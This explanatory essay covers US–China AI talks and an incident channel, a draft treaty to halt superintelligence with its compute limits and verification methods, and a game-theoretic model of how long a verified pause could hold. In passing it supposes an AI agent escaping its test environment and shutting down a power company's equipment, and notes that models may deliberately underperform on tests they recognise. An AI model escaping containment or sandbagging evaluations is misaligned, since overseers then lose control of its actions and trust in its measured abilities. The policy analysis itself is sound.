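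They returned to the subject when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The leaders agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which China's State Council published on its website. Officials held a first round in September during trade consultations. During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the governments agreed to hold another exchange in November and open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

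The two sides use different terms for AI in describing this agreement. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems that exceed the best humans. The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States Reach Eight Points of Consensus* (2026), uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout.

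The difference in names matters because the White House text doesn't define an incident. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether an "SI incident" includes a bank shutdown caused by an ordinary customer-service program's mistake. A joint glossary would be tedious to write, but it would prevent an argument over definitions during a crisis.

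Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the US–China dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend modest talks in which the two countries exchange technical practices on problems such as cyber attacks and unreliable models, without discussing export controls or anything resembling arms control. They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, which they think the 2024 Geneva meeting failed to do. Keeping chips off the agenda would protect the talks from the most bitter dispute between the two countries, but it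 would also rule out trading chip controls for a limit on AI development.

### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November.

The next day Bessent announced a result that went beyond testing. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These promises differ, because an autonomous drone that attacked a single lorry would break the first but probably not the second.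 Requiring humans to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring them to have control, and the operator with 1.2 seconds per decision would count as involved.

China's account doesn't confirm the agreement. *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump*, a Xinhua report (Yang and Wang, 2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but it mentions no military pledge, session of the dialogue or incident channel. The report uses the American name, in a literal translation of "super intelligence", only for Trump's remarks, and uses "artificial intelligence" for Xi's. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how human involvement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

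Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, but neither account shows that officials held the separate exchange promised in September or that the channel is open. The two leaders are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026.

The timing makes it hard to give the military pledge much weight. The day after Bessent announced it, the Geneva conference ended, with the United States among the governments that had blocked treaty negotiations. The administration evidently prefers an unwritten understanding with one rival, which it can interpret as it likes, to a legal text that applies to everyone.

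### How an incident channel could prevent a conflict

Scholars at CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, warn that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. For example, an AI agent being tested by an American company might escape its test environment and start shutting down equipment at a Chinese power company. An incident channel could help in such a case.

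1. The company notices the escape and tells the US government.
2. An American official with the authority to do so sends a message through the channel, stating which system is responsible, when it escaped and how to stop it.
3. A Chinese duty officer confirms that the message is genuine and passes it to the people deciding how to respond.
4. Chinese engineers compare the message with what they see on the network.
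5. If it matches, China's leaders have less reason to retaliate, and engineers on both sides can work on stopping the agent.

How much the message helps depends on whether China believes it. In a hypothetical set of 100 such attacks, 40 are deliberate and 60 are accidents. The United States reports an accident in 54 of the 60 accidental cases and falsely claims one in 12 of the 40 deliberate attacks. China then receives 66 messages, 12 of them false, so a message lowers the chance that an attack was deliberate from 40% to about 18%. If the United States claimed an accident every time, the chance would stay at 40% and the message would be useless.

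Silence would also be evidence about intent. In this example, China hears nothing after 34 attacks, 28 of them deliberate, so silence raises the chance that an attack was deliberate to about 82%. A channel that both sides expect to work could therefore make a crisis worse if officials were slow to pass on a message. This is a serious concern because, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

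Evidence makes a message more convincing, especially if a liar would lose something by providing it. For example, a deliberate attacker who handed over instructions for shutting the agent down would be ending its own attack. But such details might also reveal how the model works and where its security failed, which is a smaller version of the trade-off between transparency and security.

The best precedent for a US–China incident channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding, and operators tested it every hour.

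The hotline was useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't mistake the flight for American entry into the war. The message was quick and credible, and Soviet forces in the area could check it against what the aircraft did.

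The hotline did not slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads when the link opened and about 40,000 in 1986. An AI channel likewise wouldn't stop either country from building more powerful models or putting them into weapons. It also wouldn't help detect violations, because a government secretly breaking an agreement would be unlikely to report itself.

In 1963, the two governments' armed forces controlled the missiles and ships. Private companies build most frontier AI models, so a government may not learn of an accident until days after it begins. If the accident involves an open-weight model, the government may never learn of it. If criminals in a third country used a published Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might know less about the attack than Washington.

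### Calls that nobody answered

The Chinese and American defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

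There have been other failures. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that earlier hotlines had rung in empty rooms. This may be partly because Chinese officers can't say much until the political leadership has decided on a position. Some Chinese strategists have also worried that reliable crisis communications would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. Refusing to talk is also a way to show anger. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

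An AI channel could fail for the same reasons. Officials negotiated it alongside tariffs and soybeans, so a trade dispute could interrupt it. But an accident involving AI may be easier to discuss than a balloon or a warship, because it could embarrass either country and neither would have a territorial claim to defend.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The hourly tests of the 1963 link are a good model. The two governments could name the offices responsible, send a test message every day and rehearse a simulated accident twice a year. Duty officers could have standing permission to acknowledge an alert and ask technical questions without waiting for their leaders. A missed test would then reveal a fault or a change of political mood before an emergency. In September the two armed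 forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's list. Whether they sign it and answer calls during the next dispute over Taiwan will be better evidence of their commitment than another summit statement.

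## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and how it would be verified

Even if the US–China incident channel works perfectly, both countries can go on building any AI they like. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley want them to stop pursuing superintelligence, and the institute's leaders argue that building it with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a halt would require in fifteen treaty articles with a commentary. No government has adopted the proposal, but it includes specific numbers, so one can work out where cheating would be most likely to succeed.

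### What the treaty would forbid

The United States and China would join first and form the Executive Council that runs the agreement. Neither could usefully stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps two years before somebody else did. They therefore want nearly every other state to join, and would offer continued access to AI chips in return. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. It could accept inspections through a side agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

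The treaty would limit training by the total number of calculations a run performs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 calculations | Ban |
| More than 10^23, on a model that already existed when the treaty began | Ban |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report with all code and data, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Less than 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |

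The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 100 times as many calculations as the upper limit allows, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it by the middle of that year. Companies could keep running those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose a cautious limit on training calculations.

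The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no inspector could safely test. It therefore treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would have to measure a run's size but not judge its purpose, which is the hard part of enforcing the bans on biological and chemical weapons.

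The treaty would also require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Owners would keep their hardware and could use it remotely. Governments would have 120 days to declare these clusters, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared building.

The treaty's most unusual provision would restrict research. It would forbid work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on training a model across many scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue.

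### Outsiders, leavers and the path to an agreement

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort they could sabotage or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate for such an attack.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing this, since a government determined to race would have little reason to give up the hardware it needs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that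 would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

Since neither government is ready to sign, an appendix describes a possible route in six stages.

1. The two leaders issue a declaration on AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries start tracking chips.
2. Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of major training runs.
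3. The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on jobs and power.
6. The world builds it, using what they have learned.

Stage one would extend promises like the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, and the incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles part of stage two. Stage three would go much further, because nothing the two governments have agreed to so far would make either of them train a smaller model.

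### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers. The time a training run takes is the number of calculations divided by the number of chips and by the speed of each. For 1,000 chips to reach 10^24, this is

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Sixteen chips would need about five years. Scher and colleagues put it at two years, because they assume less precise numbers, which chips process faster, and 50% of top speed. On either assumption, a cluster small enough to escape declaration is a poor tool for breaking the ban when the treaty begins.

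But the number of calculations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, as researchers find better methods. If that continued, a model that needs 10^24 calculations at the start would become much easier to train in secret.

| Years after the treaty begins | Calculations needed | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 29 days | 5 years |
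| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 days | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1 day | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 hours | 22 days |

Soon after the fourth year, the same model would need fewer than 10^22 calculations, and anyone could train it without telling the authorities. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the calculations needed about sevenfold on its own.

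The authorities could keep lowering the limits, but they would also have to require declarations of ever smaller clusters, and eventually they would be inspecting home computers. Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong even if it were possible, and this is their main reason for restricting research. How long a verified pause could last therefore depends heavily on whether the research ban works.

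### Locating the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide verification into tasks and estimate how long each method would take to develop. They assume the violator is a capable state willing to spend billions of dollars. The main methods are below, with the development times estimated in November 2024.

| Task | Method | What inspectors learn | Development time |
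|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Visiting data centres and counting | Number, type and place of chips, and the inside of the building | Under 1 year |
| Locating chips | Timing each chip's replies to distant servers | Rough location | 2–4 years |
| Ruling out a large training run | Slow links between groups of chips | How the chips are connected, but no code | Under 1 year |
| Ruling out a large training run | Comparing power use and network traffic with those of an approved task | Power and traffic, plus the code during the first measurement | Under 2 years |
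| Ruling out a large training run | Repeating parts of the declared work | Potentially everything about the work, unless a trusted data centre keeps it secret | 1–5 years |
| Ruling out a large training run | A tamper-proof monitoring processor beside each chip | Whatever the parties program it to report | 2–5 years |
| Confirming evaluations | Matching digital fingerprints of models | Whether two models are identical | 1–4 years |

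These times depend on somebody doing the work. In 2025, Scher and colleagues still thought secure on-chip monitoring was two to five years away, because they knew of no significant progress since another group gave the same estimate a year earlier.

Counting chips is simple in principle, but inspectors can be fooled. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check visitors' and hosts' credentials, look for tampered labels, and make sure the equipment runs. It also suggests ordering owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which someone who had sold the chips couldn't do.

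The timing method relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to go out and back. Each chip signs its answer with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could use this method within about a year. That is more optimistic than the 2024 estimate, but they aim to catch smugglers, who have fewer resources than a state.

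Finding undeclared chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips fails first as the permitted amount of compute shrinks. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but the draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s. Epoch AI's public search for large data centres had found the locations of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Governments could do better with sales records and search warrants.

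The draft treaty's deadlines reflect this difficulty. Governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days, those above 100 within 100 days, and the rest over two years. Even a small gap in registration could matter. If Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is right and smugglers kept 1% of them hidden, they would have 6,600 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 calculations in under five days.

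A member that suspected a secret site could ask for an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious flaw because secret projects in those two countries matter most. The procedure is based on the one in the chemical weapons treaty, where blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters vote.

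### Showing that known chips are not training a large model

An inspector who has found a data centre still needs to know what it is being used for. Training a model and answering users' questions use the same basic arithmetic, so the inspector can't tell them apart just by looking at the chips.

The most practical method relies on the fact that training a model requires far more communication between chips than running one. When several groups of chips train a model together, they have to keep exchanging updates to it. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a full exchange is about 200 gigabytes. That takes nearly half an hour over a one-gigabit link, while a page of text takes a tiny fraction of a second. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow links between groups. They would check the cables and install cameras,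 without seeing any code. However, slow links could also hinder services that handle images or video, and better ways of compressing updates could defeat the limit. The treaty's ban on research into distributed training is partly meant to prevent such advances in compression.

Repeating part of the declared work gives stronger evidence. The operator keeps a log of each training run, including snapshots of the model. A verifier picks two consecutive snapshots, reruns the training from the first and checks that the result matches the second. This requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, which would be hard for the United States and China to agree on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from the network instead, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Its method produces raw evidence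 of what declared chips did but does not help find undeclared ones.

Whichever methods inspectors use, they have to account for nearly all of a large data centre's computing time. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days at the speed assumed earlier perform about 10^25 calculations. Even if the operator proves that 90% of these were for permitted work, the remaining 10% would be enough for a banned run.

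The draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites such as military data centres. No army would accept the treaty without some such concession, but a government planning to cheat would probably do so at one of those sites. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in earlier arms control.

### Confirming that a model evaluation is authentic

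States might want to test each other's models, for example to confirm that a rival's AI is not becoming more capable. Under the draft treaty, officials would test newly trained models to learn whether the limits need to change. The obvious way to cheat is to submit a weaker model than the one in use.

A digital fingerprint can prevent this. A computer converts the model's parameters and code into a short string of characters, which changes completely if anyone alters even one parameter. If the fingerprint from the test matches the one from the data centre where the model runs, the inspector can confirm that the two models are identical without seeing the parameters. The calculation must run in a protected part of the chip, or the operator could report a false fingerprint. In 2024 Nvidia's version of this protection worked on only one chip at a time, and the company had not designed it to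 resist advanced physical attacks. Until better hardware exists, inspectors could watch the tests in person, though this would put the developer's secrets at greater risk.

A test can understate a model's abilities even when there is proof of which model took it. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might not draw out the model's full ability, or that the model might deliberately do badly. This is a bigger problem now that models often recognise when they are being tested. Tests could therefore provide useful evidence that a model is dangerous, but only weak reassurance that it is safe.

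### Verifying a ban on research

A research ban has to cover ideas as well as equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures. Some would uncover secret projects, others would monitor known companies or declared chips, and a few would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Known companies are easier to monitor. Inspectors could work inside them full-time, as American nuclear regulators do at power plants, and AI could read their code and report only whether it broke the rules. The authorities could also check the code used in large training runs on declared chips for previously unknown methods. Researchers who made a discovery in secret would then struggle to use it at scale unless they had hidden chips.

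Secret data centres are the hardest to detect, because research needs little equipment. About half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, according to research that Scher cites. The draft treaty lets anyone keep sixteen without declaring them. Some of the most important methods show their full benefit only in larger experiments, which are easier to notice, but a patient group could still make a lot of progress.

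Scher therefore relies mainly on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to expose secret projects. Members could reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10–30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Members could also offer informants and their families asylum. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so intelligence agencies could track where many of them work.

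Making the research a crime would also deter most researchers. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the computation needed to reach a given AI ability would fall by about 10% a year instead of two thirds, which would make the treaty far more durable. But the researchers who continued might be the best-funded ones, working for a government.

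Whistleblowers can help only while secret projects need people. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up AI research very much. That is no longer a safe assumption, because AI now does a growing share of the leading developers' research. A treaty that let everyone keep running today's models would require checks on what those models were working on, and this problem gets worse with every new model released before a treaty begins. Software could scan the models' instructions and answers for forbidden research, but only on declared chips, and users might disguise the work.

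### Objections to a halt

Critics can fairly say that the treaty would concentrate power. Governments would track researchers and gather chips into fewer buildings, and Scher warns that some of the proposed measures could aid political repression. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because an obedient superintelligence built by a company might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That reply is persuasive mainly to people who expect superintelligence soon. It also doesn't address the balance of power between states. The United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, and the changes would apply to every other member.

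The treaty would also give up real benefits, as Scher and colleagues admit. It would keep existing models running and let officials exempt safe projects, such as medical tools and self-driving cars, from the training limits. They justify giving up the other benefits by arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. That argument depends largely on whether the 10% is right. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. The treaty would also give up more now than when it was drafted, because models have become much more capable.

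Scher and colleagues say they can't predict how well their measures would work against secret state projects. Leaders might have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the treaty to race against it. Destroying all AI chips would make cheating much slower, but Scher and colleagues reject this because they think monitoring is feasible and the chips are useful.

They also concede that the political will does not exist, and reply that leaders who understood the danger would act. Some might, but others could understand the argument and still disagree. The staged path is a better reply, because tracking chips and developing ways to inspect them would be useful under many weaker agreements. Avellar and Grunewald make a similar case for starting with export controls, where governments can test these methods now.

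### Could the same methods work for neurotechnology?

None of these sources discusses neurotechnology, but the way the devices work suggests there is no single input that inspectors could count as they would AI chips.

| Method for AI | Nearest counterpart for neurotechnology | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Counting implants from factory and surgical records | Misses headsets, which many companies can make |
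| Looking for large buildings and power use | None | A headset runs on a small battery |
| Limiting training calculations | Limiting the strength and length of brain stimulation | A patient and a pilot may receive the same dose |
| Slowing the links between chips | Building headsets without the circuits needed for stimulation | Does not limit what anyone does with the recordings |
| Repeating declared work | Running stored brain signals through the declared decoder | Exposes soldiers' neural data |
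| Matching a model's fingerprint | Matching the decoder software | The decoder changes as it adapts to each user |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The same, plus interviews with test subjects | Soldiers may be afraid to speak |

Implants are the most promising case for verification. If states banned them in healthy combat pilots, inspectors could X-ray a random sample. If 5% of an air force's pilots had implants, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The scans would reveal nothing about aircraft or tactics, so this check would be much less intrusive than reading a military AI model's code. However, pilots might reasonably object, and the air force could leave some of them off the list it gave inspectors.

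A ban on stimulation by headset would be far harder to verify with physical checks, so inspectors would have to depend on people to report violations. This would be easier for neurotechnology than for AI. A secret AI project might need only a few researchers and a locked room of chips, but nobody can develop a brain stimulator for pilots without testing it on people, who may later talk. In the United States, ethics boards review experiments on people, and researchers register clinical trials; Scher cites both as models for registering AI research. States could require their military laboratories to register trials of brain devices too. A soldier ordered to take part in an unregistered trial would then have a definite violation to report, if somebody outside the chain of command was willing to listen.

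## How long a verified pause could hold

Inspectors can take months to uncover a secret AI project, so a pause is safe only if the other side still has time to respond once they find it. This response window closes when the cheating side gains a decisive advantage. In November 2026, the economist Li Gan published a model that estimates the response window for a pause in frontier AI and how much monitoring the pause requires. In the model's main example, an agreement that two countries would join voluntarily becomes unsustainable after about 19 months, even if neither has cheated.

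### When only one side stops

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed and the leader halts, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + u) / s months,

where s is the share of the gap it copies each month and u is the ratio of copying to its own research when the leader stops.

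Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader and advances 4.9 units a month, 3.9 of them by copying. The gap is then 29.4 units, and the follower copies about 13% of it each month. If the leader halts and that percentage stays the same, copying slows as the gap shrinks. Six months after the halt, copying adds only 1.2 units a month and nearly a third of the gap remains. The follower catches up 12 months after the halt.

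The 12 months is an assumption. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and plans for AI, and worked out how much copying they imply. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, and a follower that copied nothing would catch up in six months.

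In the model, a 12-month halt by the leading country, with safety research continuing, cuts the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. These figures rely on the AI Futures Project's judgement that development at full speed carries a 75% risk. They also assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, the halt only reduces the risk from 99% to 94%.

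Slowing down instead of stopping can increase global risk. One rule in the model slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. That makes the leader's own AI safer, but the follower draws close at the most dangerous stage, and global risk rises from 80% to 97%.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has tried a small pause of its own. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei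 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The delay probably slows AI progress by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

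Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests both proposals using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. These delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

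These delays would fit easily within the 12 months that Gan's leader can spare, but a company has closer rivals than a country does. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. According to the statement, competition discourages both companies and countries from slowing down alone.

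Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". A week after announcing the delay, he said the United States should pause only if China does too, and that the chances were "very low" but "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Gan's model gives that idea some support, because in the model a leader could stop for several months without losing its place. But if copying matters less than the model assumes, the United States would have much less time to reach a deal.

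### What it takes to deter a breakout

When both countries pause, each can still gain by cheating. Gan gives the two countries the same payoffs, ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| T: it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| C: both pause | 2.5 |
| R: both race | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

These numbers come from invented values for survival (1) and strategic control (4). The countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. For example, C, each country's payoff when both pause, is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

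The countries first agree on a level of monitoring, m, the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat. Each pays its share in advance, then decides whether to comply. A cheat goes undetected for the whole response window of w months with probability e^(−mw). If monitoring exposes it in time, the other country restarts development and both get R. The threat to restart is credible because that country would get 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

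Complying therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

C ≥ R(1 − e^(−mw)) + T e^(−mw),

which simplifies to

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)) = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

ξ (xi) measures how tempting it is to cheat. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

There is also a limit to what the countries will pay. Monitoring costs each of them η (eta) times m, with η set at 27, and a country joins only if the agreement still beats racing after that cost. So m can be at most

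(C − R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month.

The agreement is possible at first because the lower limit, 0.032, is below the upper limit, 0.056. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

This is weak security. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout still has a 68% chance of success. It is unattractive only because its expected payoff, with a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0, is 2.5, the same as for complying. A government that thought its survival was at stake would probably want a rival's breakout to be much less likely to succeed. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would accept. Even with the most monitoring they would accept, a breakout at the start of the pause would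 succeed about half the time.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A secret project that begins in month 24 therefore has 16 times the compute of one that begins on the first day, and does its own research four times as fast. Copying doesn't speed up, so the window shrinks by about half rather than three quarters.

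| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation fails after month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

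A treaty that set a fixed deadline for detecting violations would therefore become less safe over time. Detecting a breakout within ten months is soon enough if it begins at the start of the pause, but if it begins in month 12, the follower will overtake the leader before the ten months are up. Negotiators could shorten the deadline on a schedule or plan an earlier restart.

Countries could also limit new chips. In Gan's model, this window shrinks as compute grows, even if nobody discovers anything, and would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. The fixed training limits in the draft treaty on superintelligence erode for a different reason, which is that researchers find better methods. Compute may also grow more slowly than Gan assumes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that economic uncertainty and longer development cycles will soon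 slow its growth.

### What changes the date

The date depends heavily on the model's inputs.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
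| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never starts |
| The rivals are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal and a six-month lead is decisive | Never starts |
| The leader would gain 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

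If monitoring costs half as much, the calculation stops at month 31.8 because a breakout begun then could not succeed before the planned 36-month pause ends.

Delays in restarting shorten the time a pause can hold because they use up the response window. A government that takes two months to act on a finding cuts that time by eight months. It could avoid some of this loss by deciding in advance who can order a restart and which data centres would take part.

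Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. Gan estimates that if the follower did as much safety research as the leader during a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe under the agreement would fall by about a third. In the game, this raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating becomes less tempting and each country will pay for more monitoring. But the calculation leaves out the cost of verifying the safety research. The agreement lasts longer than in the main example only if this verification raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

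Rivals have less time to respond when they are similar. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need to copy its work would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so an agreement can't start at the baseline cost of monitoring, though it can at half that cost.

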